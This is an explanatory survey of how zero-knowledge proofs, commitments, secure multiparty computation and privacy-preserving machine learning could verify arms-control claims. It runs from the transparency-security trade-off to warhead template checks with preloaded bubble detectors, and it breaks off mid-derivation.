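# Zero-knowledge proofs and privacy-preserving machine learning for verifying arms-control and bargaining claims

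## Why states withhold information, and the cryptographic tools that could help

Arms-control verification means checking whether a state keeps to the weapons limits it has accepted. Normally, inspectors visit bases and factories, count missiles and take measurements. Granting this access has a drawback for the state, because inspectors usually see more than the fact they came to check. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on procedures by which one party convinces another that a claim is true while revealing little else. Since about 2012, researchers have tried to apply this work to arms control, first for nuclear warheads and later for cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence (AI).

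Before a warhead is dismantled, an inspector must confirm that the sealed container holds a real weapon, since a state that hands over a dummy keeps the weapon. The inspector must do this without learning the weapon's design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser's group, describes this requirement as a paradox, because inspectors need high confidence in an object about which they may learn nothing. A neutron image of the container would show whether the weapon is real, but an earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, rules it out because the image itself contains classified information. The traditional remedy is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, hides it and shows only a green or a red light. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection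 protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could abuse such a device to siphon off secret data, and the owner could abuse it to make harmless objects pass as warheads.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces the general scarcity of arms control to this kind of conflict. It starts from a puzzle posed by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight when war is so destructive that both sides should prefer to settle on its likely result. Arming raises the same puzzle, since it is expensive and yet states arm almost everywhere. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state refuses to let the other side inspect, which can dispel that fear.

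Their model has two states, one that may arm and one that monitors it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm. The first state will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − c.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the new weapon, W is what the state could then expect from a conflict, V is what it would get as punishment, c is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. The left side is the penalty, where S is the surplus that both sides gain by avoiding arming and war. The cheating state loses this surplus if its effort is discovered, either because the weapon appears (probability λ) or because it does not appear but monitoring detects the work (probability τ(1 − λ)). The inequality therefore sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

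There is also a maximum to how much inspections can reveal. While checking compliance, inspectors may learn where to aim an attack or which units are weak. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to honour the deal, and the other state, foreseeing this, refuses to admit inspectors. This upper limit on openness is the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum level of openness is no higher than the maximum.

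In the model, if openness had no effect on either side's prospects in a conflict, the maximum would disappear and a deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. The model assumes that monitoring costs nothing and that enough access always yields certain detection, so this corollary is not a forecast. It does show what cryptography should aim to reduce, which is the militarily useful information leaked per unit of detection.

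In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that without a deal, a state in their model stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, not to conceal arming, which the other side already expects. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of guilt, as Iraq illustrates. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where Saddam lived, and the Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the 2003 war followed.

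Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in less extreme settings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of land and air forces because its stocks had fallen so low that the Admiralty relied on other countries not knowing. Battleships, however, took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Its negotiators fell back on access to a single production plant and a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Cryptographic tools aim to do the same with data, giving inspectors the one fact they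 need and little else.

How much the trade-off explains is debatable. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of world arming over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the trade-off rules out the intrusive monitoring they demand. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can itself make agreements possible, which suggests that the trade-off alone does not determine the outcome.

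Coe and Vaynman also note that a third party could in principle avert the problem if it had full access and reported only whether the state complies. In practice, both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and impossible to penetrate, and the United Nations inspectors in Iraq were penetrated. Cryptographers have long been interested in this situation. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) wanted a kind of proof that a designer could use in place of a trusted party who vouches for one side's honesty to the other.

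### Zero-knowledge proofs

Their invention, the zero-knowledge proof, is a procedure that convinces a verifier (the party that checks a claim) that a statement is true and conveys nothing beyond its truth. The party that makes the claim is the prover. Such a proof has three properties:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts, with probability at or close to 1.
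- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no strategy of the prover leads the verifier to accept, except with a small, stated probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** If the statement is true, the verifier learns nothing else, even by departing from the procedure.

Goldwasser and colleagues defined the last property precisely by asking what the verifier could have produced alone. Their definition uses a program, called the simulator, that is given a true statement but not the prover's secret, and that generates fake records of the whole exchange. If these records follow the same probability distribution as real ones, or one that no feasible computation can tell apart from it, then the verifier could have produced the record without the prover and has learned nothing from the exchange beyond the fact that the statement is true. The simulator doesn't need the secret because it writes both sides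 of the conversation. It can choose the verifier's question first and fit the answer to it, whereas a real prover has to commit to a position before the question comes.

*A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) gives an example with two cups. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number of balls, n, without telling him the number. She puts b balls into a bucket out of his sight and announces T = n + b, the total the bucket will hold after she pours in either cup. Bob picks a cup at random, Alice pours it in, and Bob counts the balls in the bucket. If the cups hold different numbers, the announced total can be right for at most one of them, so Alice fails with probability at least 1/2. To repeat the test, she restores the cup and prepares a fresh bucket. If she is cheating, she passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a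 thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty.

The example is not quite zero-knowledge, because Bob hears T and learns that n is at most T. Alice can reduce this leak by drawing b from a wide range. If b is equally likely to take any of B values, the distributions of T for two candidate numbers n and n′ differ by only |n − n′|/B. With at most 100 balls in a cup and a million values for b, that is at most one part in ten thousand per round. A variant on the website Portside removes the leak. Each cup holds X balls, and both players know that X is at most 100. Alice prepares two buckets that she says hold 100 − X balls each, Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, and he checks that both end up with 100. Bob sees 100 and 100 whatever X is, so the simulator is a program that prints "100, 100". Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*,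 call a physical proof perfect zero-knowledge if the observations have the same distribution for every secret that fits the claim, and statistical zero-knowledge if the distributions are only statistically indistinguishable. The Portside variant is perfect zero-knowledge by this definition, and Garfinkel's version is statistical zero-knowledge if B is large enough.

These games assume that Bob follows the rules, which rival states cannot assume of each other. An early example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows the danger. Alice claims that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. In each round, Bob secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send her a random square or y times a random square. Alice, who can recognise squares, tells him which he sent. If her claim is false, both kinds are squares and she can only guess.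 An honest Bob learns nothing, since he already knew every answer. But a dishonest Bob could send the number 42 and learn from Alice's reply whether it is a square, which he may have been unable to compute himself. The definition therefore requires a simulator for every feasible verifier, including one that cheats, and Goldwasser and colleagues had to build a more elaborate protocol to satisfy it.

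### Commitments and succinct proofs

The cups game works because Alice fixes the contents of the bucket before Bob chooses. In the digital setting a commitment does this job. It is a cryptographic seal on data that hides the data and prevents their later alteration. A common form is

C = H(m, r),

where m is the message, r is a long random value and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The prover hands over C at once and keeps m and r. To open the seal, the prover reveals both, and the verifier recomputes H(m, r) and compares.

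The commitment is hiding if C gives the verifier no usable information about m. Suppose m is the number of warheads at a base, between 0 and 500. Without r, the verifier could hash all 501 possibilities and see which one matches. A random r of 256 bits makes that search infeasible. The commitment is binding if the prover cannot find a different message m′ and a value r′ that produce the same C. No commitment can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Such an opponent could try every message and random value, which would reveal m if only one message produces C and would give a second way to open C if several do.

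At least one of the two properties therefore rests on the assumption that some computation is too hard, and such assumptions sometimes fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods based on different mathematics. In a treaty, binding has to last only until the prover opens the seal, but hiding may have to last for decades, because a rival can store C today and wait for a better method of attack. A state with long-lived secrets therefore has reason to choose a commitment that hides unconditionally and to accept a computational assumption for binding.

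With commitments, zero-knowledge proofs can cover many kinds of statements. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements whose written proofs a computer can check quickly. These include most claims a state might want to make about its own records, such as that a sealed list has no more than 500 entries or that no serial number occurs twice.

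Interactive proofs of this kind convince only the verifier who picked the questions. An inspector who showed the record to an ally would prove nothing, since a simulator could have written it. A succinct proof, or zk-SNARK, is a short zero-knowledge proof that a computation was done correctly. Anyone can check it without exchanging messages with the prover or seeing the prover's data. Garfinkel dates the technique to 2010 and notes its main weakness, which is that many versions need a preliminary setup that produces a secret by-product (called "toxic waste"), and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Rival states could run the setup jointly, using a method that prevents forgery as long as at least one participant destroys its share of the secret. Each state would then need to trust only itself. A related type, the zk-STARK, needs no such setup, though in 2018 its proofs were about a thousand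 times larger.

### Computing on data that stay secret

A prover who holds all the relevant data can use only proofs and commitments. Other tools are for when several parties hold the data or the verifier supplies its own test. Garfinkel groups these tools with zero-knowledge proofs as forms of structured transparency, which aims to allow the agreed use of information while preventing other uses.

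**Secure multiparty computation** is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Suppose three states want to know their combined number of warheads. A state with 240 splits its number into three random-looking shares, such as 7,113, 4,905 and 8,222, which add up to 20,240 and so give 240 when only the last four digits are counted. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other states, which do the same with their own numbers. Each state then adds the shares it holds and publishes the sum. The last four digits of the three sums added together give the total. No single share reveals anything about the number it came from. Garfinkel traces the general idea to Andrew Yao's work of 1982 and its first economically significant use to a Danish sugar-beet auction in 2008, in which more than a thousand bidders found the winning bids without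 disclosing the rest.

The participants have to trust that not too many of them will collude, though in some protocols one honest party is enough to protect the data. Even a flawless protocol can't stop a state from entering a false number. It also can't stop two of three states from combining their numbers and subtracting them from the total to get the third's. This second problem is called residual leakage, which is what the verifier can infer about a secret from the permitted answers. Because cryptography protects only the calculation, the parties still have to decide whether the answer is safe to release.

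**Homomorphic encryption** allows computation on data without decrypting it. The owner encrypts the data and keeps the key, another party runs the calculation without seeing the data, and only the owner can read the result. This is slightly awkward for verification because the owner is usually the state under suspicion. It would have to prove that it had decrypted the result honestly, and it would need some assurance that the other party had run the agreed calculation. Craig Gentry found the first scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009. In a text that dates mostly from 2017, Garfinkel estimated very roughly that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of a billion, compared with about a thousand for training a deep learning system under secure multiparty computation. Schemes and hardware have both improved since.

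A **secure enclave** is much faster. It is a hardware-protected part of a processor that isolates data and attests which program ran on them. The owner sends in encrypted data, the enclave decrypts and processes them internally, and only the agreed recipients get the output. The attestation is a digital signature made with a key inside the chip, so everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer. They must also trust that whoever holds the machine cannot open it or read its secrets from side effects such as timing and power use. Researchers have broken commercial enclaves in this way more than once. Both kinds of trust are difficult between rival states, because one may house the machine and the other the manufacturer.

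The remaining two tools come from **privacy-preserving machine learning**, a set of methods for training or running a model on data that the model's operator cannot read. The field also uses all three techniques described above. In **federated learning**, the data stay with their holders. A coordinator sends each holder a copy of its model, and each holder trains the copy on local data and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator then averages these changes to update its model. Each holder's changes can reveal a surprising amount about the underlying data, so the holders must either trust the coordinator or use secure multiparty computation so that it sees only the average.

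**Differential privacy** limits residual leakage by adding random noise to answers. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results R,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

In differential privacy, setting the privacy parameter ε to 0.1 means that the presence of any one record changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.1. In the basic arrangement, a curator holds the raw data and gives outsiders only noisy answers. Outsiders have to trust the curator to compute honestly, and the people in the records have to trust it to add the noise and limit the number of questions, since each answer leaks a little information and the leaks accumulate. Differential privacy fits arms control imperfectly because it protects single records, whereas states often want to hide totals, and because the noise blurs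 the count that a treaty may cap.

### Data and the world

All of these tools share the limitation that they rely on facts both sides must already accept. A card trick in the introductory text *zk-SNARKs* illustrates this limitation. A player can prove that a face-down card is red by turning up all the black cards in the rest of the deck. The opponent learns the colour and nothing more. The proof is convincing only because both players know that a deck contains 26 black cards and that this deck is genuine.

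States have no such shared knowledge of each other's arsenals. A government could commit to a list of 400 warheads and prove in zero knowledge that the list has fewer than 500 entries, while hiding another 200 warheads in a tunnel. The proof would be sound, but it would only establish a fact about the list. Two further conditions must hold for it to show that the government is complying with a treaty. The first is input verification, the assurance that the data entering a computation are authentic and describe the real world. Here, each entry on the list must correspond to an actual warhead. The second is exhaustiveness, which means that a declaration leaves out nothing it should list. (This is different from the completeness of a proof system, which means that proofs of true statements are accepted.) Philippe and colleagues work on physical zero-knowledge proofs, which a prover performs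 on the objects themselves, as with the cups. These proofs partly meet the first condition, but they don't help with the second, because an inspector can test only the objects that the host presents. Finding undeclared warheads still requires satellites, spies and inspectors with the right to search for them.

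## The proposals of Garfinkel and of Trask and colleagues

In 2016 the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly so that no single party controls them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher there, then wrote *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences* (2017), a survey of newer cryptography and its possible political effects, including easier verification of agreements. The survey covered homomorphic encryption but left out secure multiparty computation for lack of space. Garfinkel's 2021 report, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, keeps most of the earlier text and adds secure multiparty computation. The addition matters for treaties because Garfinkel thinks this technique could do most of what homomorphic encryption does, far more efficiently.

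### Treaty monitoring as surveillance

Garfinkel starts with policing before turning to treaties. An officer who searches a bag by hand for a weapon also sees everything else in it. A bomb-sniffing dog signals only whether the bag contains explosives, so if the dog is reliable, the rest of the contents stay private. Garfinkel argues that computers could extend this to many other searches. As AI improves, programs will take over more of the work of human analysts, such as recognising faces on video or noticing suspicious payments. In principle, a program can do any of this analysis under secure computation, so the agency that runs it never has to hold the data in readable form. Agencies such as the US National Security Agency already limit which records an analyst may view, but they collect the readable data first, so the protection depends on their own restraint.

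Garfinkel sees monitoring an agreement as a form of surveillance whose subject has signed the agreement. It is intrusive in the same way, and it can expose more than weapons designs. Inspections under chemical agreements, for example, put private companies' business secrets at risk. Intrusiveness also made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran harder to negotiate, though the parties eventually accepted it. Attempts to reduce intrusion can also reduce assurance that the parties are complying. If a program could do the inspectors' analysis without showing them the data, a state could have that assurance without most of the intrusion.

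The comparison with policing hides a difficulty. In the domestic scheme that Garfinkel sketches, telephone and internet companies hold the data, and the suspects have no hand in supplying them. In treaty monitoring, the state under suspicion usually controls the site, the records and the network. An Estonian project illustrates why this matters. Its developers used secure multiparty computation to look for tax fraud by comparing companies' declared sales and purchases without exposing their accounts. Every sale appears in two companies' books, so a false entry in one conflicts with the other unless both companies lie. A warhead appears only in its owner's books. (Estonia did not adopt the system in the end.)

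Garfinkel says the idea would require extremely large advances in AI and similar advances in the efficiency of secure computation. The AI would mainly need to be more accurate, especially at detecting rare events. If one shipment in 10,000 is illicit and a program wrongly flags 1% of the legal ones, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real violation. When Garfinkel wrote, he could cite only experts who expected computers to match humans at all tasks within a century. AI systems have since become good at reading documents, images and code, so the necessary advances in AI look far less remote than in 2017. But treaty violations are still so rare that developers have few real cases on which to test a program.

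The second condition depends on how much data the parties need to process. Garfinkel noted that available computing power and bandwidth had historically grown about a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, growth alone would offset the thousandfold overhead of training a deep learning system under secure multiparty computation in 15 years. He already considered the overhead manageable for short computations. Adding up a few thousand declared numbers is therefore practical, but analysing years of video from a missile base would take much more computation.

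Someone must also vouch that the program does what the parties agreed on. Garfinkel suggests that an agency could use a succinct proof to show that it ran the approved program, and perhaps that the program is as accurate as promised, without publishing the program.

### Costs before and after a deal

To judge what such tools could change between states, Garfinkel borrows the concept of transaction costs from economics. Search costs are the costs of finding a partner and learning enough to see that a deal would benefit both sides. Bargaining costs arise in settling the terms. Commitment costs include monitoring, arbitration, threats of punishment and the expected losses from cheating. A rational party refuses a deal if its share of these costs exceeds its share of the benefits. In symbols, a deal requires

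Bᵢ > Sᵢ + Nᵢ + Mᵢ for every party i,

where B is the party's benefit and S, N and M are its search, bargaining and commitment costs. Because the condition applies to each party separately, a treaty that would bring large gains overall still fails if one state has to expose too much.

Exposing secrets is a search cost if it happens before the deal and a commitment cost if it happens afterwards. For example, a government that wants to impress a rival with its cyberweapons during negotiations faces a search cost, because it can hardly do so without revealing details and so making the weapons less effective. Admitting inspectors to a factory once a treaty is in force is a commitment cost. Garfinkel expects non-intrusive methods to lower both costs, and connects them to the two explanations of war that he considers the most powerful, which are that states have reasons to keep information private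 and that they cannot bind themselves to keep their promises.

Verification solves only part of the commitment problem, because a state that detects cheating still has to respond to it. Garfinkel notes that agreements with financial penalties, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, rely on violators to pay voluntarily. States could instead place large deposits in a smart contract, a blockchain program that transfers money automatically when set conditions are met. A state would lose its deposit if a quorum of other states, or a set of sensors, reported a violation, even if the report was false. Garfinkel thinks states are unlikely to use smart contracts this way, because the contracts would have to be exceptionally reliable.

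Garfinkel also does not think it especially likely that non-intrusive inspection will do much to reduce conflict between states, even in the long run, partly because some of the most important secrets, such as a state's resolve, do not suit these techniques. He still recommends studying them, because wars and arms races do so much damage that even a modest tool deserves attention. His example of resolve concerns search costs, which arise before a deal. After a deal, the facts to be verified are more often counts, serial numbers and computer records, which are easier to express in a form that a proof can cover.

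### Four problems and five components

Garfinkel also worked on a more general account of the same aim, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). In this account, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about which parties may learn a given fact, when they may learn it, and how they may use it. Trask and colleagues discuss only how to enforce the standards and leave the choice of standards to the people concerned, who in arms control are the negotiators.

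They identify three obstacles, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth, the edit problem.

The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can keep it, pass it on or use it for something else. An inspector who has seen the layout of a base can't give that knowledge back. The bundling problem is that it is often hard to share one fact without revealing others, sometimes because nobody would believe the fact alone. A driver's licence shows that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows their address, and a birth date cut out of the card would convince no one. The edit problem is that whoever stores the information can alter it before sending it, without the recipient noticing.

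An overseer with full access could deal with all of these, but it would then know more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. For example, the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

Trask and colleagues concede that no technology can truly solve the copy problem. The tools get around it by keeping the data with their owner and releasing only an answer. They argue that this requires some combination of five components: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance.

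### One claim through the five components

Suppose two rival states agree to deploy no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads each, the ceiling set by the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. One of them wants to prove that it complies without revealing how many warheads it keeps at any base. It has 50 bases, and it seals the number at each one in a separate cryptographic commitment. Cryptography can provide almost all of the input privacy and output verification, but only part of the output privacy and flow governance, and only the easier half of input verification.

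**Input privacy** is the ability to process information without reading it. Since the declaring state holds all 50 numbers, a zero-knowledge proof is enough. The state proves that the sealed numbers add up to at most 1,550. It must also prove that each number lies between 0 and, say, 500, because otherwise it could enter −200 for one base to cancel out 200 warheads at another. Secure multiparty computation becomes useful if the rival has secret data of its own. For example, the rival might have a list of suspected bases from satellite images and want to learn only how many are missing from the declaration. Garfinkel describes a police version of this comparison, in which investigators search phone records from several crime scenes for people who were present at more than one.

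**Output verification** is the ability to check how an answer was produced. The same proof provides it, since a false total would pass only with a small, stated probability. The commitments also solve the edit problem, because once the state hands them over, it can no longer change a number without detection. Trask and colleagues see the combination of input privacy and output verification as a remedy for recursive oversight. An auditor can confirm that the sum is correct without reading the list, so nobody has to trust the auditor with it.

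**Output privacy** means the recipient cannot infer the data from the answer. The answer "at most 1,550" reveals very little. But if the treaty let the rival choose a new threshold each time, 11 yes-or-no answers would reveal the exact total, because each answer can halve the remaining range and 2¹¹ is 2,048, which is more than 1,550.

Trask and colleagues' main tool for this component is differential privacy, which suits medical statistics better than a weapons limit. Suppose the limit is 1,550 warheads, ε is 0.1, and the noisy check wrongly flags a state exactly at the limit 1% of the time. Each extra warhead can multiply the probability of being flagged by at most e^0.1. The state would therefore need at least 46 extra warheads to be flagged with 95% probability. Negotiators would do better to agree on a few exact questions in advance and allow no others.

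Trask and colleagues define **input verification** as the ability to check that information comes from a source the recipient trusts. They call the technical tools for it perhaps the most promising and the least used of all. The basic tool is the digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. This works well for the driver's licence because the bar trusts the government that signed it. In the warhead case, the signer is the state under suspicion, so the signature proves only that the state made the declaration, not that its numbers are true.

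Inspectors have to supply the rest. Suppose that five of the 50 bases hold more warheads than their sealed numbers indicate. The inspectors choose ten bases at random, the state opens those ten seals, and the inspectors count. The probability that they visit at least one of the five false bases is

1 − C(45, 10)/C(50, 10) ≈ 0.69,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bases from n. Cryptography makes the inspection more useful, since the state had to fix all 50 numbers before it knew which bases the inspectors would choose. The price is that the inspectors learn ten of the numbers.

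*Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from the privacy-software developer OpenMined, explains the principle with medical data. A researcher wants to train a model on breast-cancer records offered by 635 owners, but she may not look at the records. She can trust the 40 owners that are well-known hospitals. To check an unknown owner, she trains a model on its records and tests the model on data she already trusts. Some initial trust is necessary, but a small amount can support a larger system. In the same way, the ten inspected bases provide a basis for trust in the 40 bases that nobody visited.

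Cameras could replace some visits. Garfinkel explains how a photograph can carry evidence of its date. A trusted timestamp shows that the image existed by a certain moment. If the picture also contains something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's newspaper, its makers must have finished it after that information appeared. When the two moments are close together, a forger has little time. In a treaty, the rival could send a random number for the host to display beside the warheads. But AI systems now generate realistic images in seconds, so this method is weaker than when Garfinkel described it. A tamper-proof camera that signs its own pictures does not rely on forgery being slow, but both states must trust its manufacturer.

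None of the five components deals with exhaustiveness, because they all concern information that enters the system, and information about a hidden warhead never does. Trask and colleagues give the example of an election authority that publishes the result with cryptographic evidence, so that each voter can confirm that the count includes their vote. Voters can detect omissions this way because each of them knows of one vote and has a reason to look for it. Nobody outside the state has similar knowledge of a secret warhead. Garfinkel also warns that proving non-existence is much harder than proving existence.

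**Flow governance** determines who can change the arrangement, which here means who may add a question, order the state to open a seal or respond to a failed check. The state could split the keys to its seals into shares and prove that the keys are the right ones. OpenMined distinguishes consensus schemes, in which every shareholder must agree, from threshold schemes, in which a set number is enough. If both states must agree to open a seal, the suspected state has a veto. If a neutral body holds a third share and any two shares suffice, the veto disappears, but the rival and the neutral body could together open all 50 seals. OpenMined regards shared control as a solution to recursive oversight. In this example, it replaces trust in a single overseer with trust that two particular parties will not collude.

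Cryptography also cannot establish whether a discrepancy of three warheads is cheating or a clerical error, or force a state to submit next year's declaration. Dafoe argues in *AI Governance* that third-party institutions may be invaluable for verifying compliance and ruling on violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its field. The five components would let such a body work with less access to secrets, but the parties would still need it.

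### Cooperation between rivals

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme on how AI could help people, organisations and machines to cooperate. They distinguish situations of pure common interest from those with mixed motives, in which the parties' interests partly conflict and problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. They expect much research to concentrate on common interest, and they call for more work on mixed motives. Arms control is a mixed-motive situation, since both sides gain from avoiding a war or an arms race but each could gain more by cheating.

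The distinction affects which of the five components a system needs. Trask and colleagues give the example of households that share data from smart electricity meters to save energy. They conclude that this system probably does not need input or output verification, because nobody has a reason to falsify anything. Rival states do have a reason, so a treaty needs both kinds of verification, and cryptography helps least with input verification.

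Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and suggest that cryptography and trusted hardware may help with commitment. In their example of pandemic preparedness, governments need to communicate reliably about sensitive matters, such as whether an outbreak has occurred. They also need to keep promises to share supplies when a crisis gives them strong reasons not to. A zero-knowledge proof about warheads helps most directly with communication, because the rival can believe the claim without trusting the state that makes it. The proof covers only the numbers that the state sealed on a given day. To make it part of a commitment, the states would have to repeat the check and penalize any state that refused it.

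Garfinkel, like Dafoe and colleagues, points out that better tools for cooperation can also serve coercion, and gives the example of extortion, which becomes easier when a state can bind itself to carry out a threat. Similarly, a government that could prove it has a powerful weapon, without revealing how the weapon works, might use the proof to reach a settlement that reflects its real strength, or to frighten a weaker neighbour into giving way.

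## Comparing nuclear warheads without recording their design

A proof about a sealed list of warheads doesn't show that the entries correspond to real weapons. An inspector has to measure the object itself to establish that, and treaties have mostly avoided this step. New START limited deployed warheads, so its inspectors could concentrate on missiles and bombers, which are large and easy to count. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or that gave credit for dismantling them, would need a way to check the warheads themselves.

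In *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, Wellerstein (2016), a historian of nuclear secrecy, considers whether American and Russian designers still have secrets worth hiding from each other. A rival that knew a warhead's exact composition could estimate the neutron dose needed to disable it and plan a defence accordingly. Knowing the exact amounts of plutonium or uranium might also point other nuclear states towards new designs. Wellerstein regards the search for inspections that don't reveal warhead designs as a somewhat contorted way around secrecy rules, but reports the view that the secrecy is unlikely to end before states need to verify warheads. Wellerstein adds that such inspections might be useful even if states shared their designs, because they would remove the need for trust.

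### Attributes, templates and information barriers

Inspectors can compare a sealed container with another warhead or check it for agreed, unclassified properties, which is called an attribute check. From 1996 to 2002, for example, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an attribute-check system that would confirm only the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass, and limits on its mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). An attribute check needs no genuine warhead for comparison, but the host, the state that owns the items, knows exactly what will pass. If the minimum is 2 kg and its warheads contain 4 kg, it can remove nearly half the plutonium from each and still pass.

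A template check compares the item with a reference warhead, the template, that the inspector already accepts as genuine. Glaser and colleagues favour this approach for deep cuts in arsenals because it can distinguish types of warhead and detect missing material. However, the measurements form a detailed and highly classified fingerprint of the weapon.

For both kinds of check, engineers have traditionally relied on information barriers, which display only a green or red light. The host must establish that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must establish that it works as designed and that the light reflects a real measurement (authentication). Any access that helps one side inspect the device also gives that side a chance to tamper with it.

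Philippe and colleagues describe the barrier as a substitute for a trusted third party, and ask who supplies it and who has custody of it last. Project teams usually conclude that the host will supply it. This makes certification fairly simple but authentication extremely difficult, because the host could have built in a hidden switch. The inspector can't take the device apart afterwards, since it has processed secret data.

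Equipment from the inspector's side has problems too, because the host can get access to it. Under New START, inspectors who brought their own neutron counters had to send them, or copies, 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble them during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and it stored them between uses. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, demonstrated what a host might do with such access to a more complex device. They altered a software library on a gamma-ray detector so that it duplicated 10% of the recorded events between 2 and 3 pm, the hour of an imaginary inspection. A warhead with 10% of its gamma-emitting material missing would then have looked complete. The analysis program was unchanged, so a check of its code would not have revealed the tampering.

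To detect tampering, they ran the detector through 100 random combinations of settings, including clock times, before handing it over, and repeated the same sequence when it came back. The untampered system raised no alarm, while the altered one crossed the alarm threshold in 38 runs. However, the test used a caesium source, so it would have missed an attack that activated only in front of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The method is also of limited use for information barriers, which release too little data to compare. Vavrek and colleagues conclude that authentication remains an open problem in arms control.

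Philippe and colleagues propose a single-use barrier as one option. The inspector supplies it, and the host operates it inside a box that blocks radio signals, then commits to the one-bit result. The host keeps the device, may take it apart, and releases the result once satisfied that the device contains no hidden function. The researchers focus mainly, though, on methods that never record the secret.

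### How the preloaded detectors work

The protocol of Glaser, Barak and Goldston is a measurement based on the game with two cups and a bucket. In their 2012 version, the detectors were hypothetical. Each would start from a random value and keep only three binary digits of its neutron count, so a single reading would look random and only the difference between two readings would carry information.

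A year later, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, replaced these with bubble detectors, an existing technology. A bubble detector is a tube of gel that contains tiny superheated droplets. When a fast enough neutron interacts with a droplet, the droplet expands into a visible bubble that stays in place. Bubbles from successive exposures therefore add up, and the detector needs no electronics.

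The protocol runs as follows:

1. The parties select a template, ideally from a missile or bomber on active duty. They seal it and the other items in containers and bring them to one site.
2. They agree on a number N_max, which is the count a detector would reach if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspector names the orientation of the containers and the detector positions to use.
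4. In private, the host exposes a set of detectors for each item to neutrons. Where it expects a genuine warhead to let through μ counts, it preloads the detector with about N_max − μ. The preloads together form a negative of the warhead's image, and opaque covers hide them.
5. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
6. The neutron source irradiates each item, and both parties monitor its output.
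7. They count the bubbles. Behind a genuine item, every detector should hold about N_max, whatever the warhead's design.

The source produces neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV), which penetrate heavy materials well. The neutrons that pass straight through form the image. Additional detectors at wide angles would pick up scattered neutrons and those released by fission, whose signal is more sensitive to a change of material.

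A flat average alone would not guarantee secrecy, because random fluctuations around the average could also carry information. Here the physics helps. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for independent random events, whose variance equals its mean. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so

Poisson(N_max − μ) + Poisson(μ) = Poisson(N_max).

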